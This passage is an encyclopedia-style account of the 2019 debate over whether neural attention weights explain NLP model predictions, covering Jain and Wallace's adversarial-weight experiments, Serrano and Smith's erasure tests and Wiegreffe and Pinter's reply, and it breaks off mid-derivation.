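# Sofia Serrano and the 2019 debate over attention weights as explanations

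## Attention weights and Jain and Wallace's challenge, to May 2019

Attention is a component of many neural networks that process language. It gives every item in a sequence, usually a word, a nonnegative number called an attention weight. The weights sum to 1 and set how much each item contributes to the summary the network uses to make its prediction. They are easy to display as shading over a text, and by the late 2010s researchers commonly interpreted the most darkly shaded words as the reasons for the prediction.

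In 2019, several papers in natural language processing (NLP) asked whether attention weights can be read as explanations. The dispute began with *Attention is not Explanation*, by Jain and Wallace of Northeastern University, which argued that they cannot. A few months later, Sofia Serrano, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, and her colleague Noah Smith published *Is Attention Interpretable?*, which tested whether the weights correctly rank the items that an attention layer receives.

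### How attention works

Attention came into NLP through machine translation. Earlier neural translators encoded the whole source sentence as a single fixed-length vector (a list of numbers) and did badly on long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept one vector per source word instead. For each word of the translation, their network computed a new weighted sum of those vectors.

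The models in the 2019 dispute were mostly simpler than translation models. One example is a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. It first turns each word into a vector. An encoder then replaces each vector with a new one, hₜ for the word at position t, which also carries information from other words. The usual encoder at the time was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes the text once in each direction, updates a running memory at every word and joins the two results. In "what a waste of time", the vector at "waste" therefore carries information about the words on both sides of it.

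Next the attention layer gives each vector a score. In additive attention, the form that Bahdanau and colleagues introduced, the score is

eₜ = vᵀ tanh(W₁hₜ + W₂Q)

The network learns v, W₁ and W₂ in training, and tanh squashes each entry to between −1 and 1. Q is a query, for example the vector of a question that the network has to answer about the text. A film review comes with no question, so a plain classifier can drop that term. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into weights:

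αₜ = exp(eₜ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ)

Three words with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The layer multiplies each vector by its weight and adds the results to get Σₜ αₜhₜ. A final layer maps that sum to a probability for each class.

Everything the final layer receives has gone through the weighted sum, so a word with a weight of 0.67 can seem to have contributed two thirds of the result. Bahdanau and colleagues had already read their weights in roughly this way. They plotted them as a grid of grey squares and took the bright squares to show which source words had mattered for each French word. In one example, the weights followed "European Economic Area" backwards, as the French word order requires. For classifiers, the weights are usually shown as a heatmap, with each word of the text shaded by its weight. Jain and Wallace quote Jiwei Li and colleagues, who in a 2016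 paper called attention "an important way to explain the workings of neural models". In a footnote to the conference version of their own paper, Jain and Wallace admit that one of them had himself presented attention as a source of interpretability.

An attention weight belongs to the encoder's vector hₜ, which may contain information from anywhere in the text, but a heatmap shows that weight over the single word at position t. Jain and Wallace agreed on this problem with two of their critics, Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter, in a 2020 paper the four wrote together, *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*. They wrote that weights over context-mixed vectors reflect "unknown interactions between all input tokens" and not the importance of single words.

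### Faithful and plausible explanations

Much of the dispute is about what "explanation" means. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the definitions that NLP researchers now tend to cite. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A heatmap that shades "waste" in a bad review is very plausible, but nobody can tell by looking at it whether it is faithful.

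Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, it may be worse than one the judge would have dismissed. They also argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgment, since a person who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. Checking whether people make better decisions with the explanation doesn't help either. A system could shade random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with the shading than without it, even though the shading has nothing to do with how the model works.

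Jain and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it reflects the information the model actually used. Without a faithful explanation, they point out, a user can't know whether the model relied on something like a person's gender. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, makes the same distinction. It also notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers test faithfulness through proxies, each with its own assumptions.

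Jain and Wallace framed their question in terms of "transparency", by which they meant whether the words with high weights are responsible for the output. In the vocabulary above, that is a question about faithfulness. They proposed two proxies for it. If attention explains predictions, then

- attention weights should correlate with other measures of how important each word is;
- different attention weights should produce different predictions, and where they don't, the alternative weights have just as good a claim to be the explanation.

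Jain and Wallace posted their paper in February 2019, revised it in May and presented it in June in Minneapolis at NAACL, one of the main NLP conferences. The revision followed an online argument over a blog post, which was an early version of Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). In the revised paper, Jain and Wallace thank Wiegreffe and Pinter for their comments and Serrano for discussions.

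Jain and Wallace tested models on seven two-way classification tasks, including ones on film reviews, news topics, tweets about drug side effects and hospital discharge summaries. They also tested models on answering questions about news articles and short artificial stories, and on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

### Do the weights agree with other measures of importance?

Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with gradient-based scores, which measure the rate at which the output changes when the input for one word changes slightly. They held the attention weights fixed while computing these scores because they wanted to know how much the output depends on a word given the amount of attention that the heatmap shows for it.

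The other comparison was with leave-one-out importance, which is cruder and easier to picture. To compute it, researchers delete one word, run the whole model again, and record how much the output changes, repeating this for every word.

Each method ranks the words in a text. Jain and Wallace compared these rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones, and −1 for reversed ones.

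In the May revision, the mean correlation between attention and gradients with a BiLSTM encoder ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets and classes. Ignoring ties, the two rankings therefore agreed on 54 to 74 percent of word pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. Attention's correlation with leave-one-out scores was no higher, at 0.05 to 0.44. The conference version gives a slightly different range for gradients, −0.02 to 0.49, and similar results overall. On long texts almost every correlation was statistically significant, but significance shows only that some relation exists.

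Jain and Wallace then replaced the BiLSTM with an "averaging" encoder, which passes each word's vector through one small layer without mixing in information from neighbouring words. With this encoder, the mean correlations with gradients ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. In the conference version, the mean for baseball posts, in a task that separates baseball from hockey, rose from 0.07 to 0.79. The simpler encoder also predicted about as well as the BiLSTM on the classification tasks, though it was much worse at question answering.

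Some of that jump follows from the arithmetic. When words don't mix and the weights stay fixed, the gradient for a word is its attention weight times a factor that depends on the word's own vector, apart from a constant that all the words share, so attention and gradients are almost bound to agree to some extent. In a BiLSTM, each word affects the output through the vectors at many positions, and its gradient adds up contributions that carry the weights of all those positions. But leave-one-out scores don't hold the weights fixed, and attention still agreed with them better under the averaging encoder, by about 0.375 on average in the conference version. The contrast therefore looks real, and it fits Jain and Wallace's suspicion that the encoder is responsible.

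Jain and Wallace are fairly careful about what they conclude from low correlations. They say that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not "ground truth", that gradients in nonlinear networks can be hard for people to interpret, and that how much correlation to demand is subjective. They also concede a problem with Kendall's τ. Most words in a long review hardly matter, so their ranking is close to arbitrary, but the measure counts pairs of these words along with the rest.

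Jain and Wallace respond to the noise problem by arguing that noise should hurt every comparison equally, but gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other better than BiLSTM attention agreed with either, by roughly 0.2 to 0.25 on average (the sentence-pair task was an exception in the May revision). This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because a person reading a heatmap mostly looks at the top few words, and attention might still agree with the other measures about those and disagree only about the lower-ranked words. Jain and Wallace leave that possibility open.

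### Would other weights have changed the prediction?

To test the second requirement, Jain and Wallace changed only the attention weights, keeping the trained model and its encoded vectors fixed. They needed separate measures of how much the weights and the output changed.

For outputs they used total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of class probabilities:

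TVD(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) = ½ Σᵢ |ŷ₁ᵢ − ŷ₂ᵢ|

With two classes, this distance is the size of the change in either class's probability. If the probability of "positive" drops from 0.90 to 0.80, the distance is 0.10.

For attention weights they used Jensen-Shannon divergence. It compares each set of weights with the average of the two, m = ½(α₁ + α₂):

JSD(α₁, α₂) = ½ KL(α₁ ‖ m) + ½ KL(α₂ ‖ m), where KL(α ‖ m) = Σₜ αₜ ln(αₜ / mₜ)

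The divergence is 0 when the two sets of weights are identical. If one set has all its weight on one word and the other has all of it on a different word, m has ½ on each word and both KL terms equal ln 2. The divergence is then about 0.69, which is the maximum for a text of any length.

In the simpler experiment, Jain and Wallace randomly shuffled each text's attention weights among its words 100 times, computed the output each time and took the median change. In many texts with one very large weight, this change was small, even though moving that weight to another word ought to affect the output noticeably.

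Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights at random to see what typically happens, but they also searched for the most extreme case. They called this adversarial attention, meaning weights that differ as much as possible from the model's own but leave the prediction nearly unchanged. They used an optimiser to find several such sets at once, each far from the original weights and from the other sets. The optimisation heavily penalised changes in the output above a set limit, which was 0.01 in total variation distance for classification and 0.05 for question answering. For each text they recorded the largest divergence from the original weights that stayed within the limit. For a significant number of texts, it was close to the maximum possible value of 0.69. Such alternatives were only slightly harder to find when one weight was dominant.

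"Attention is not Explanation" opens with a film review whose writer wonders after 15 minutes whether to leave the theatre, and later adds "what a waste of time". The model gives the review a score of 0.01, which is clearly negative, and its attention falls on "waste". Adversarial weights move the attention to "was" but leave the score at 0.01. Shuffling the weights changes the output by a median of 0.006. One version of the paper concludes that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible. The conference version makes the milder claim that highlighting "waste" is misleading insofar as other weights would have given an equivalent prediction.

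The milder wording seems right. The output function is nearly flat around a score of 0.01, so the weighted sum can shift a good deal with little change in the probability. And if the encoder has already spread information about the reviewer's displeasure across many positions, the vector at "was" may carry plenty of it. In that case, the heatmap looks absurd because readers mistake weight on that vector for weight on the word "was", which is easy to do when the encoder mixes information between positions.

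The one clear exception was the diabetes task, where the model decides whether a discharge summary carries the code for diabetes. On positive cases, as one would hope, shuffling the attention weights changed the prediction a lot, and the search for adversarial weights found only ones close to the originals. Jain and Wallace conjecture that a few words, such as "diabetic", almost determine the label by themselves, so the prediction changes sharply when the weight moves off them. Negative cases have no such word, and very different weights gave the same output for them. This is a bit discouraging for anyone who wants to use heatmaps, since they work where a reader could have guessed the reason anyway. Explanations would be more useful for sentiment, which depends on subtler combinations of words.

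Jain and Wallace's reservations about the adversarial search matter more than those about the correlations. They acknowledge that the model's own attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the adversarial weights, a point that Wiegreffe and Pinter later made central to their reply. They also tested only a few kinds of attention, and did not test translation or other text generation. Their conclusion in the May revision is therefore softer than the title. They call attention's ability to provide meaningful explanations "at best, questionable", especially with a complex encoder.

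Jain and Wallace also accept that a prediction may have several valid explanations. A negative review might contain ten critical phrases, any two of which would be enough for a negative verdict. A heatmap that shades only two of them is incomplete but not false, even if another heatmap shades two others. Jain and Wallace would want the model to highlight all ten, but they allow that someone else could reasonably accept a sufficient explanation. For that person, the existence of a second heatmap is much weaker evidence against the first.

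## Serrano and Smith's erasure tests, June 2019

Serrano and Smith posted *Is Attention Interpretable?* in June 2019, and it appeared that July in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics meeting in Florence. Serrano was then a doctoral student advised by Smith. Serrano and Smith describe Jain and Wallace's study as independent and contemporaneous, but they also thank Jain and Wallace for helpful conversations, and Jain and Wallace had already thanked Serrano.

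Jain and Wallace had looked for other heatmaps that would give the same prediction. Serrano and Smith instead tested whether the weights the model actually produced ranked items correctly by importance. They took a heatmap to imply that an item with a higher weight mattered more to the output. The ranked items are the vectors that reach the attention layer, regardless of what the encoder has done to them. A model could therefore pass the test even if its encoder had moved all the information about "waste" to the vector at "time", as long as attention gave that vector a high weight.

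Serrano and Smith call this the lowest standard "that attention might be expected to meet". Even if attention weights met it, a heatmap over words might not be faithful. Failure would still be quite damaging, because it is hard to see how weights that misrank the vectors could reliably rank the words behind them.

Researchers often check an explanation method on texts where they know which words the model must have used. Serrano (2024) explains in her doctoral dissertation, *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work*, that this check doesn't work for the narrow question, because the encoder may have moved the crucial information into any of the vectors. The only option left was to interfere with the model and see what changed.

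### Erasing items at the attention layer

Serrano and Smith set the attention weights of some items to zero, rescaled the other weights so that they summed to 1 again, and reran the classification layer. If the erased items had a total weight of A, each remaining weight becomes

αᵢ′ = αᵢ / (1 − A)

If the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, erasing the first and rescaling the other two to sum to 1 gives them weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. Without rescaling, the summary vector would shrink towards zero, which never happens in training, so the model's output might be poor evidence of its normal behaviour.

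The encoder does not run again, so the remaining vectors keep any information they already had from the erased one. This is the main difference from Jain and Wallace's leave-one-out scores, which they computed by rerunning the whole model.

Serrano and Smith measured the effect of an erasure by the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's class probabilities before and after it. They also recorded whether the erasure caused a decision flip, a change in the class that the model ranks first. Neither measure uses the correct labels, since a wrong prediction can also have a faithful explanation.

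Serrano and Smith trained classifiers on four datasets. Those trained on Yahoo Answers sort questions into ten topics. Those trained on IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews predict the rating, with ten classes for IMDB and five for the other two. Jain and Wallace used a different, two-class IMDB dataset, so the two papers' IMDB figures are not directly comparable.

Half of the models were hierarchical attention networks, a 2016 design with two layers of attention. The lower layer combines the words of each sentence into a sentence vector, and the upper layer combines the sentence vectors into a summary of the document. The other half were "flat" networks with a single attention layer over all the words. Serrano and Smith tested only the final attention layer, so the weights they studied applied to sentences in the hierarchical models (4 to 16 per text on average, depending on the dataset) and to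 words in the flat ones (73 to 395).

They also varied the encoder. Some models had a recurrent encoder much like Jain and Wallace's BiLSTM. Others had a convolutional encoder, which mixes each item only with its two nearest neighbours on either side. The rest had no encoder. The two layouts, three encoder settings and four datasets gave 24 models in total.

### Erasing one item

In the simplest test, Serrano and Smith erased the item with the highest attention weight, then separately erased a different item chosen at random, and compared the effects. The table gives the results for the hierarchical models with recurrent encoders, as percentages of test texts.

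| Dataset | Only the top item flips the decision | Only the random item does | Both do | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

When only one of the two erasures changes the decision, it is usually the erasure of the top item. This result supports attention weights as explanations, and it held in all 24 models, though the gap was only 3.3 to 2.1 in one of them (hierarchical and convolutional, on Yahoo Answers). The gap was mostly far wider in the flat models, for example 14.5 to 0.1 on IMDB with a recurrent encoder. But the test is easy to pass, because a random word out of several hundred nearly always has a tiny weight.

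Erasing the top item also nearly always produced a larger divergence in the class probabilities than erasing the random one. In the exceptions, the two items usually had similar attention weights.

Erasing the item with the highest attention weight flipped the decision in only 9.2 percent of texts for Yahoo Answers, 14.4 percent for IMDB, 10.3 percent for Amazon and 10.4 percent for Yelp. Even when that item's weight exceeded a randomly chosen item's by 0.4, erasing either one often had nearly the same effect.

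Serrano and Smith suggest that redundancy is part of the reason. Several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to classify it by topic. They still found the result surprising for models that typically weigh ten or fewer sentences. Erasing one item at a time can't distinguish a text with many good clues from one where the highest attention weight is on the wrong clue.

### Erasing down a ranking

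Serrano and Smith erased items cumulatively from the top of a ranking until the decision flipped. If the ranking is good, the decision should depend on the items at the top, so it should flip early.

Ideally, Serrano and Smith would have compared the number of erased items with the smallest number that could flip the decision. Finding that number means trying every subset, and a text of 100 words has about 10³⁰ of them, so they compared attention with other rankings instead. If another ranking flips the decision with fewer erasures, then the set erased in attention order is not the smallest, even if nobody knows what the smallest set is.

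They compared four rankings:

- a random order;
- attention weights, from highest to lowest;
- gradients, also from highest to lowest, where an item's gradient is the rate at which the probability of the predicted class rises as that item's attention weight increases;
- the gradient multiplied by the attention weight.

An invented example shows how attention can do badly here. Suppose a model chooses between classes A and B, and its attention layer weighs four items. An item's contribution is the margin by which A's score would exceed B's if that item had all the weight. Because the final layer is linear, the model's actual margin is the average of the four contributions, weighted by attention.

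| Item | Attention weight | Contribution to A's margin | Weight × contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.15 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −1 | −0.10 |

The margin is 0.08 − 0.15 + 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.43, so the model predicts A. Erasing items in order of attention weight removes item 1 first, which raises the margin to 0.35 / 0.6 ≈ 0.58. Removing item 2 as well raises it to 0.5 / 0.3 ≈ 1.67, because item 2 was evidence for B. Removing item 3 as well lowers the margin to −1 and flips the decision, after three of four possible erasures. Erasing item 3 alone would flip the decision, with a margin of −0.17 / 0.8 ≈ −0.21. Both gradient-based rankings would start with item 3.

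Attention fails in this example because a weight is never negative. It sets how much an item counts, but it carries no information about which class the item favours or how strongly. Algebra makes the point more general. For two classes, if the original margin is m, erasing a set of items S changes it to

(m − Σᵢ∈S αᵢcᵢ) / (1 − A)

where cᵢ is an item's contribution. The decision flips exactly when the erased products αᵢcᵢ add up to more than m. The quickest way to get there is to erase the largest products first, and that is the order that gradient times attention gives, so long as the final layer adds no constant to the scores. With five or ten classes the guarantee no longer holds, since the decision can flip to any of several other classes. Serrano and Smith accordingly don't treat either gradient ranking as a gold standard. But it's no great surprise that rankings with information about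 direction did better on this test than a ranking without it.

Ranking by gradients worked much better than ranking by attention. Of the 24 models, 16 had encoders. In ten of these, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures than the attention ranking to flip the model's decision for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the texts where gradients needed fewer erasures outnumbered those where attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. Multiplying the gradient by the attention weight often reduced the number of erasures slightly further. Attention often beat the random order, so the weights carry some information about importance.

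In 14 of the 24 models, erasing only the item with the highest gradient flipped fewer decisions than erasing only the item with the highest attention weight. An item can have a steep gradient but so little weight that removing it changes almost nothing. The product ranking avoids this problem, and erasing its top item flipped more decisions than erasing attention's in every model. In the flat IMDB model without an encoder, for example, erasing the top item flipped 27.9 percent of decisions under attention, 11.4 percent under gradients and 36.8 percent under the product. The gradient ranking's overall advantage must therefore have come mostly from texts that needed several erasures.

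In the appendix of the 2019 paper, Serrano and Smith added up the original attention weight that each ranking had erased by the time of the flip, instead of counting the erased items. For most models, the totals under the gradient-based rankings were often lower than those under attention by around 0.25 or more. Serrano uses this result in the dissertation to answer the objection that the rankings might agree about the heavily weighted items and differ only among the tiny weights, which no reader of a heatmap would try to put in order. If that were true, the totals would have been nearly equal. The gradient rankings must often have passed over items with substantial weight, which a reader would have noticed on a heatmap. The result also bears on a possibility that Jain and Wallace had left open, that attention is right about the top few words and wrong only further down.

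### Late flips and the encoder

Under every ranking, many models kept their original decision until a large fraction of the items had been erased. In several models, the median text needed all or nearly all of its items erased before the decision changed. If the decision held until only one item remained, Serrano and Smith erased that item by replacing the attention layer's output with a vector of zeros. They excluded texts whose decision still did not change. A change at this last step therefore shows only that the last remaining item still supported the original class. They were especially struck by the flat recurrent models, where an explanation might have to include hundreds of words. They point out that nobody could take in such a large set at once, even if it were the smallest possible.

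However, late flips alone are weak evidence against attention. If a reviewer complains in fifty places, even a perfect ranking will need many erasures to flip the decision. The test measures which items are necessary for the model's decision, and someone who is content with a sufficient explanation may not need to know that. The comparison between rankings is better evidence, because redundancy in the text affects all of them.

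Serrano and Smith suspected that the recurrent encoder added redundancy by copying the signal from a few informative words into the vectors of many others. Their results fit this. In the flat models, flips came much sooner with a convolutional encoder, which can spread information only to nearby words. The effect was weaker in the hierarchical models, probably because a sentence and its neighbours already make up much of a short document.

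Without an encoder, a much smaller fraction of items had to be removed to change the model's decision. Attention ranked items about as well as gradients did, or better, though ranking by the product of the two often required still fewer removals. But these simpler models were 1.5 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate, depending on the dataset and layout.

Without an encoder, random erasure also mostly flipped decisions faster, especially on Amazon reviews, and Serrano and Smith take this as a sign that the decisions were more brittle. Fewer erasures therefore don't by themselves mean better attention. Attention's improvement relative to gradients is more informative.

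Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, reran the erasure test and measured how similar the encoder's vectors are within a text. They used the average cosine similarity between each vector and their mean, which is 1 when all the vectors point the same way. In ordinary LSTM models it ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across their datasets, far above the values for randomly oriented vectors. If the vectors are nearly the same, all weighted averages of them are too, and it hardly matters which ones an experimenter erases.

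Mohankumar and colleagues then trained LSTMs with a penalty for similarity between vectors, which cut measured similarity by 71 to 93 percent and left accuracy broadly comparable. When they erased items in order of attention, the ordinary models flipped late on several datasets, as Serrano and Smith's had, and the modified ones flipped much sooner. Paraphrase detection was an exception, perhaps because that task requires the whole sentence. In question answering even the ordinary models flipped quickly, since they tended to attend to the answer word itself and so lost it early. This is fairly good evidence that similar vectors cause late flips. But the test compared attention only with a random order, so erasing items in order of gradients might have flipped the modified models with fewer erasures as well.

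### Comparison with Jain and Wallace

Both 2019 papers attribute much of the problem to encoders that spread information across positions. Jain and Wallace write that a complex encoder may "entangle" the inputs, and Serrano and Smith think this may partly explain why predictions in both studies depended so little on particular vectors.

The papers establish different things, though. Jain and Wallace challenged the claim that attention shows which words were responsible for the whole model's output. Someone could accept all their correlations and still maintain that attention correctly ranks the vectors it receives, and that the encoder alone makes the heatmap misleading. Serrano and Smith's results count against that view, at least for models with encoders. Their results also don't depend on a search for strange attention weights that the model might never produce. Erasure does create unusual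 weights, particularly after hundreds of items have been removed, but this problem applies to every ranking.

Serrano and Smith's conclusion is milder than the title *Attention is not Explanation*. In their abstract, they call attention a noisy predictor of importance and "by no means a fail-safe indicator". They are blunter in the paper's closing sentence, writing that "as an importance ranking, it fails to explain model decisions", while allowing that attention may be interpretable in other ways. The abstract fits the results better, since attention usually beat random choice and was competitive with gradients when there was no encoder.

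Serrano and Smith acknowledge that they tested only text classification, where small erasures often leave the decision unchanged. In translation or language modelling, almost any erasure might change the output, so researchers would learn little from a changed output and would need another threshold for a meaningful change.

They also tied importance to the class that the model ranks first. In the invented example, item 2 has a good deal of weight and pushes the model towards B. If an important item were one that pushes strongly towards any class, item 2's high attention ranking would be partly justified. Serrano and Smith acknowledge this looser definition but don't test it, partly because it is unclear how to compare influence across several classes without decision flips as a guide.

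Serrano and Smith tested only additive attention, and only in each model's last attention layer. Jain and Wallace had also tried scaled dot-product attention, which scores items by multiplying vectors together, and got generally comparable results. Neither pair tested multi-head attention, which computes several sets of weights in parallel, or self-attention, which computes a new vector for each item in a sequence by weighting the items in that same sequence. Serrano and Smith warn that these variants, and the lower layers of large models, might behave differently.

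## Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply, August to November 2019

The reply to Jain and Wallace began as a blog post on Medium by Yuval Pinter, a doctoral student at Georgia Tech. Sarthak Jain answered with his own post. Pinter and a fellow student, Sarah Wiegreffe, then developed the argument into a paper, *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019). They posted it in August 2019 and presented it that November in Hong Kong at EMNLP, another of the main NLP conferences.

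### The blog posts

In their joint talk *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*, Jain and Wiegreffe (2023) revisited both posts. Pinter had complained that "explanation" can mean many things, that rank correlation is not always an appropriate measure, and that Jain and Wallace had treated attention weights as independent of the rest of the model.

Jain conceded that he and Wallace had assumed any explanation must be faithful and hadn't made this clear enough. He accepted that a long tail of unimportant words can artificially lower a rank correlation. He also agreed that a prediction may have several valid causes, but asked whether attention can show which of them the model used. And he agreed that researchers should judge the whole attention mechanism rather than a single heatmap, but asked why, in that case, they keep printing heatmaps for a handful of examples.

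Jain and Wallace added matching caveats to their May revision. By August, Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation experiments convincing and did not contest them. Their paper addresses the other half of *Attention is not Explanation*, where Jain and Wallace replaced the model's attention weights with different ones.

### The two objections

Training adjusts the parameters that produce the attention weights together with the encoder and the final layer, so each part suits the others. Jain and Wallace kept the rest of the model fixed and replaced its attention weights with ones from outside. Wiegreffe and Pinter object that people took attention weights to be informative because the model had learned to produce them, and that the replacement weights lack this link to the model.

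They also object that the adversarial search had too much freedom, because it found weights for each text separately. Jain and Wallace's IMDB test set has 4,356 reviews averaging 179 words. Weights for a review of that length have 178 free values, so the search could set roughly 775,000 numbers across the test set. A real attention layer has to produce all of those weights from one set of parameters, learned on other texts.

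The other objection is that there can be more than one valid explanation. People often explain their past actions with a plausible story that may not describe what went on in their heads. If an explanation only has to be plausible, a second heatmap doesn't discredit the first. Only human judges could then say whether a heatmap is any good, and Jain and Wallace didn't use human judges.

Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this defence covers only plausible explanations. For faithful ones, they call the uniqueness requirement well defined and see value in it. If a model can produce very different weights for the same prediction, the weights won't show how the input led to the output. Jain and Wallace had meant faithfulness, so this objection mostly corrects their wording, while the objection about detached weights weakens their argument more.

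*Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2020) gives an example of an explanation that is faithful but not plausible. A system predicts rain and explains that the god of thunder is angry. Nobody would find this satisfying, but if the system really relied on that belief, its designers would need to know.

### Uniform weights and random seeds

Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether attention helps on these tasks. They trained BiLSTM classifiers with every attention weight fixed at 1/T, where T is the number of words, and compared their F1 scores with those of ordinary attention models. F1 combines the share of predicted positives that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model finds, and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

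On the diabetes task, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 with uniform attention weights. On AG News, the news-topic task, it fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. If a model does about as well without attention, changing the weights should have little effect on its predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore dropped AG News and the baseball and hockey posts from the later tests. That left diabetes, a task on types of anemia, and two sets of film reviews: IMDb and the shorter Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST).

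Next they trained each model with eight random seeds, which determine things like its starting parameters, to measure how much attention weights normally vary between runs. The weights were fairly stable on SST. They varied a lot on discharge summaries without the diabetes code, so it is less impressive that an adversarial search could find very different weights there.

Seed variation can also count against attention. If retraining changes the heatmap but not the prediction, the heatmap depends partly on chance. Jain and Wiegreffe give this as a possible reading of the results in their 2023 talk. It isn't conclusive, since two training runs may produce models that rely on different words, in which case both heatmaps could be accurate.

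### Attention weights as a guide for a simpler model

Wiegreffe and Pinter also used the BiLSTM's attention weights in a model that can't mix information between words. This was the same kind of network as Jain and Wallace's averaging model, except that its attention weights came from another model. If these weights are higher on informative words, the simple model should do well.

On IMDb, the simple model reached an F1 of 0.905 with the BiLSTM's weights, 0.863 with uniform weights, and 0.700 with weights from an adversarially trained model. Wiegreffe and Pinter reported in their conference talk that the BiLSTM's weights also worked better than weights the simple model had learned itself. They concluded that trained attention captures something real about which words matter, and that an adversary can't easily imitate it.

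The anemia task was the exception, because adversarial weights were useful guides there too. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that most of its examples are positive and that positive summaries tend to contain a few telltale words, which an adversary can't easily avoid. The adversarial weights were also closer to the originals on this task, with an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of about 0.58, compared with more than 0.61 on the other tasks.

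This is good evidence that attention weights carry information about the task, but weaker evidence about how the BiLSTM made a particular decision. The weight on "waste" may help a second model because "waste" is a useful word in film reviews generally, even if the BiLSTM gets most of its evidence from other positions. The adversary's poor result is also partly due to its training, which pushed its weights away from the original ones. If the original weights were on informative words, the adversary's had to go to uninformative ones.

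### Training a whole adversarial model

The adversarial weights in that comparison came from Wiegreffe and Pinter's most ambitious test, which was meant to repair Jain and Wallace's search. They trained a complete second model to imitate the first one's predictions while attending to different words. For each text, training minimised

L = TVD(ŷ′, ŷ) − λ KL(α′ ‖ α)

where ŷ and α are the original model's class probabilities and attention weights, and ŷ′ and α′ are the new model's. The first term penalises different predictions. The second rewards different attention, and λ sets how much that reward counts. With λ at 0, the new model only imitates predictions, and its attention stayed close to the original, with an average divergence of 0.04 to 0.10.

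The table lists the models with the highest F1 among those whose attention diverged from the original by more than 0.4 on average (the maximum is 0.69).

| Dataset | λ | F1 | Average change in prediction (TVD) | Average divergence in attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.0002 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.0005 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.000525 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
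| IMDb | 0.0008 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

All four models classified about as well as the originals. On IMDb, F1 was 0.906 with a divergence of 0.405, and the probability of a class changed by only 1.4 percentage points on average. A larger λ raised the IMDb divergence to 0.691, almost the maximum, and F1 was still 0.888. On Diabetes, however, F1 dropped to about 0.64 as the divergence reached its maximum.

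These results partly support Jain and Wallace. A trained attention layer now produces the adversarial weights, with one set of parameters for the whole dataset rather than a separate search on every text, so the complaint about detached weights doesn't apply. Wiegreffe and Pinter say they have confirmed Jain and Wallace's hypothesis for LSTM models on some classification tasks, and that this should worry anyone who hopes to find the "one true, faithful interpretation" in attention weights.

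Wiegreffe and Pinter still thought Jain and Wallace had considerably exaggerated the effect. For the same divergence in attention, Jain and Wallace's search changed the predictions much less than a trained adversary did. In one example, the search moved all of the attention to a single arbitrary word, while the trained adversary left weights above 0.1 on several words.

Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, a trained adversary has the drawback that its encoder is also new. Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights of one fixed model. Wiegreffe and Pinter show that a different model can make nearly the same predictions with different attention weights, and each set of weights might be faithful to its own model. The test does show that good predictions alone aren't enough to infer that a model's attention is on sensible words. An IMDb adversary with a divergence of 0.615 still had an F1 of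 0.905, although adversarial weights were a misleading guide to the words themselves.

In their 2020 account, Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that how well attention works as a faithful explanation depends on the task and dataset.

### How far the reply reaches Serrano and Smith

Wiegreffe and Pinter cite Serrano and Smith only in a list of papers and don't test their results. Readers can therefore only infer how far Wiegreffe and Pinter's objections extend to the erasure tests.

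The objection about uniqueness does not apply to Serrano and Smith's test. They use other rankings to show that erasing fewer items would have changed the decision, not to argue that a heatmap is wrong because another gives the same prediction. A text may contain several equally small sets of items whose erasure would change the decision, and attention would pass the test if it ranked any one of these sets highest.

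The objection about detached weights might apply to Serrano and Smith's erasure tests, because erasure also overrides weights that the model learned to produce. Their paper contains a possible answer, which is that they rescaled the remaining weights to keep the summary vector from shrinking in a way that never happened in training.

The algebra gives them a stronger answer than that. Setting some weights to zero and rescaling the rest gives

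αᵢ / (1 − A) = exp(eᵢ) / Σₖ∉S exp(eₖ)

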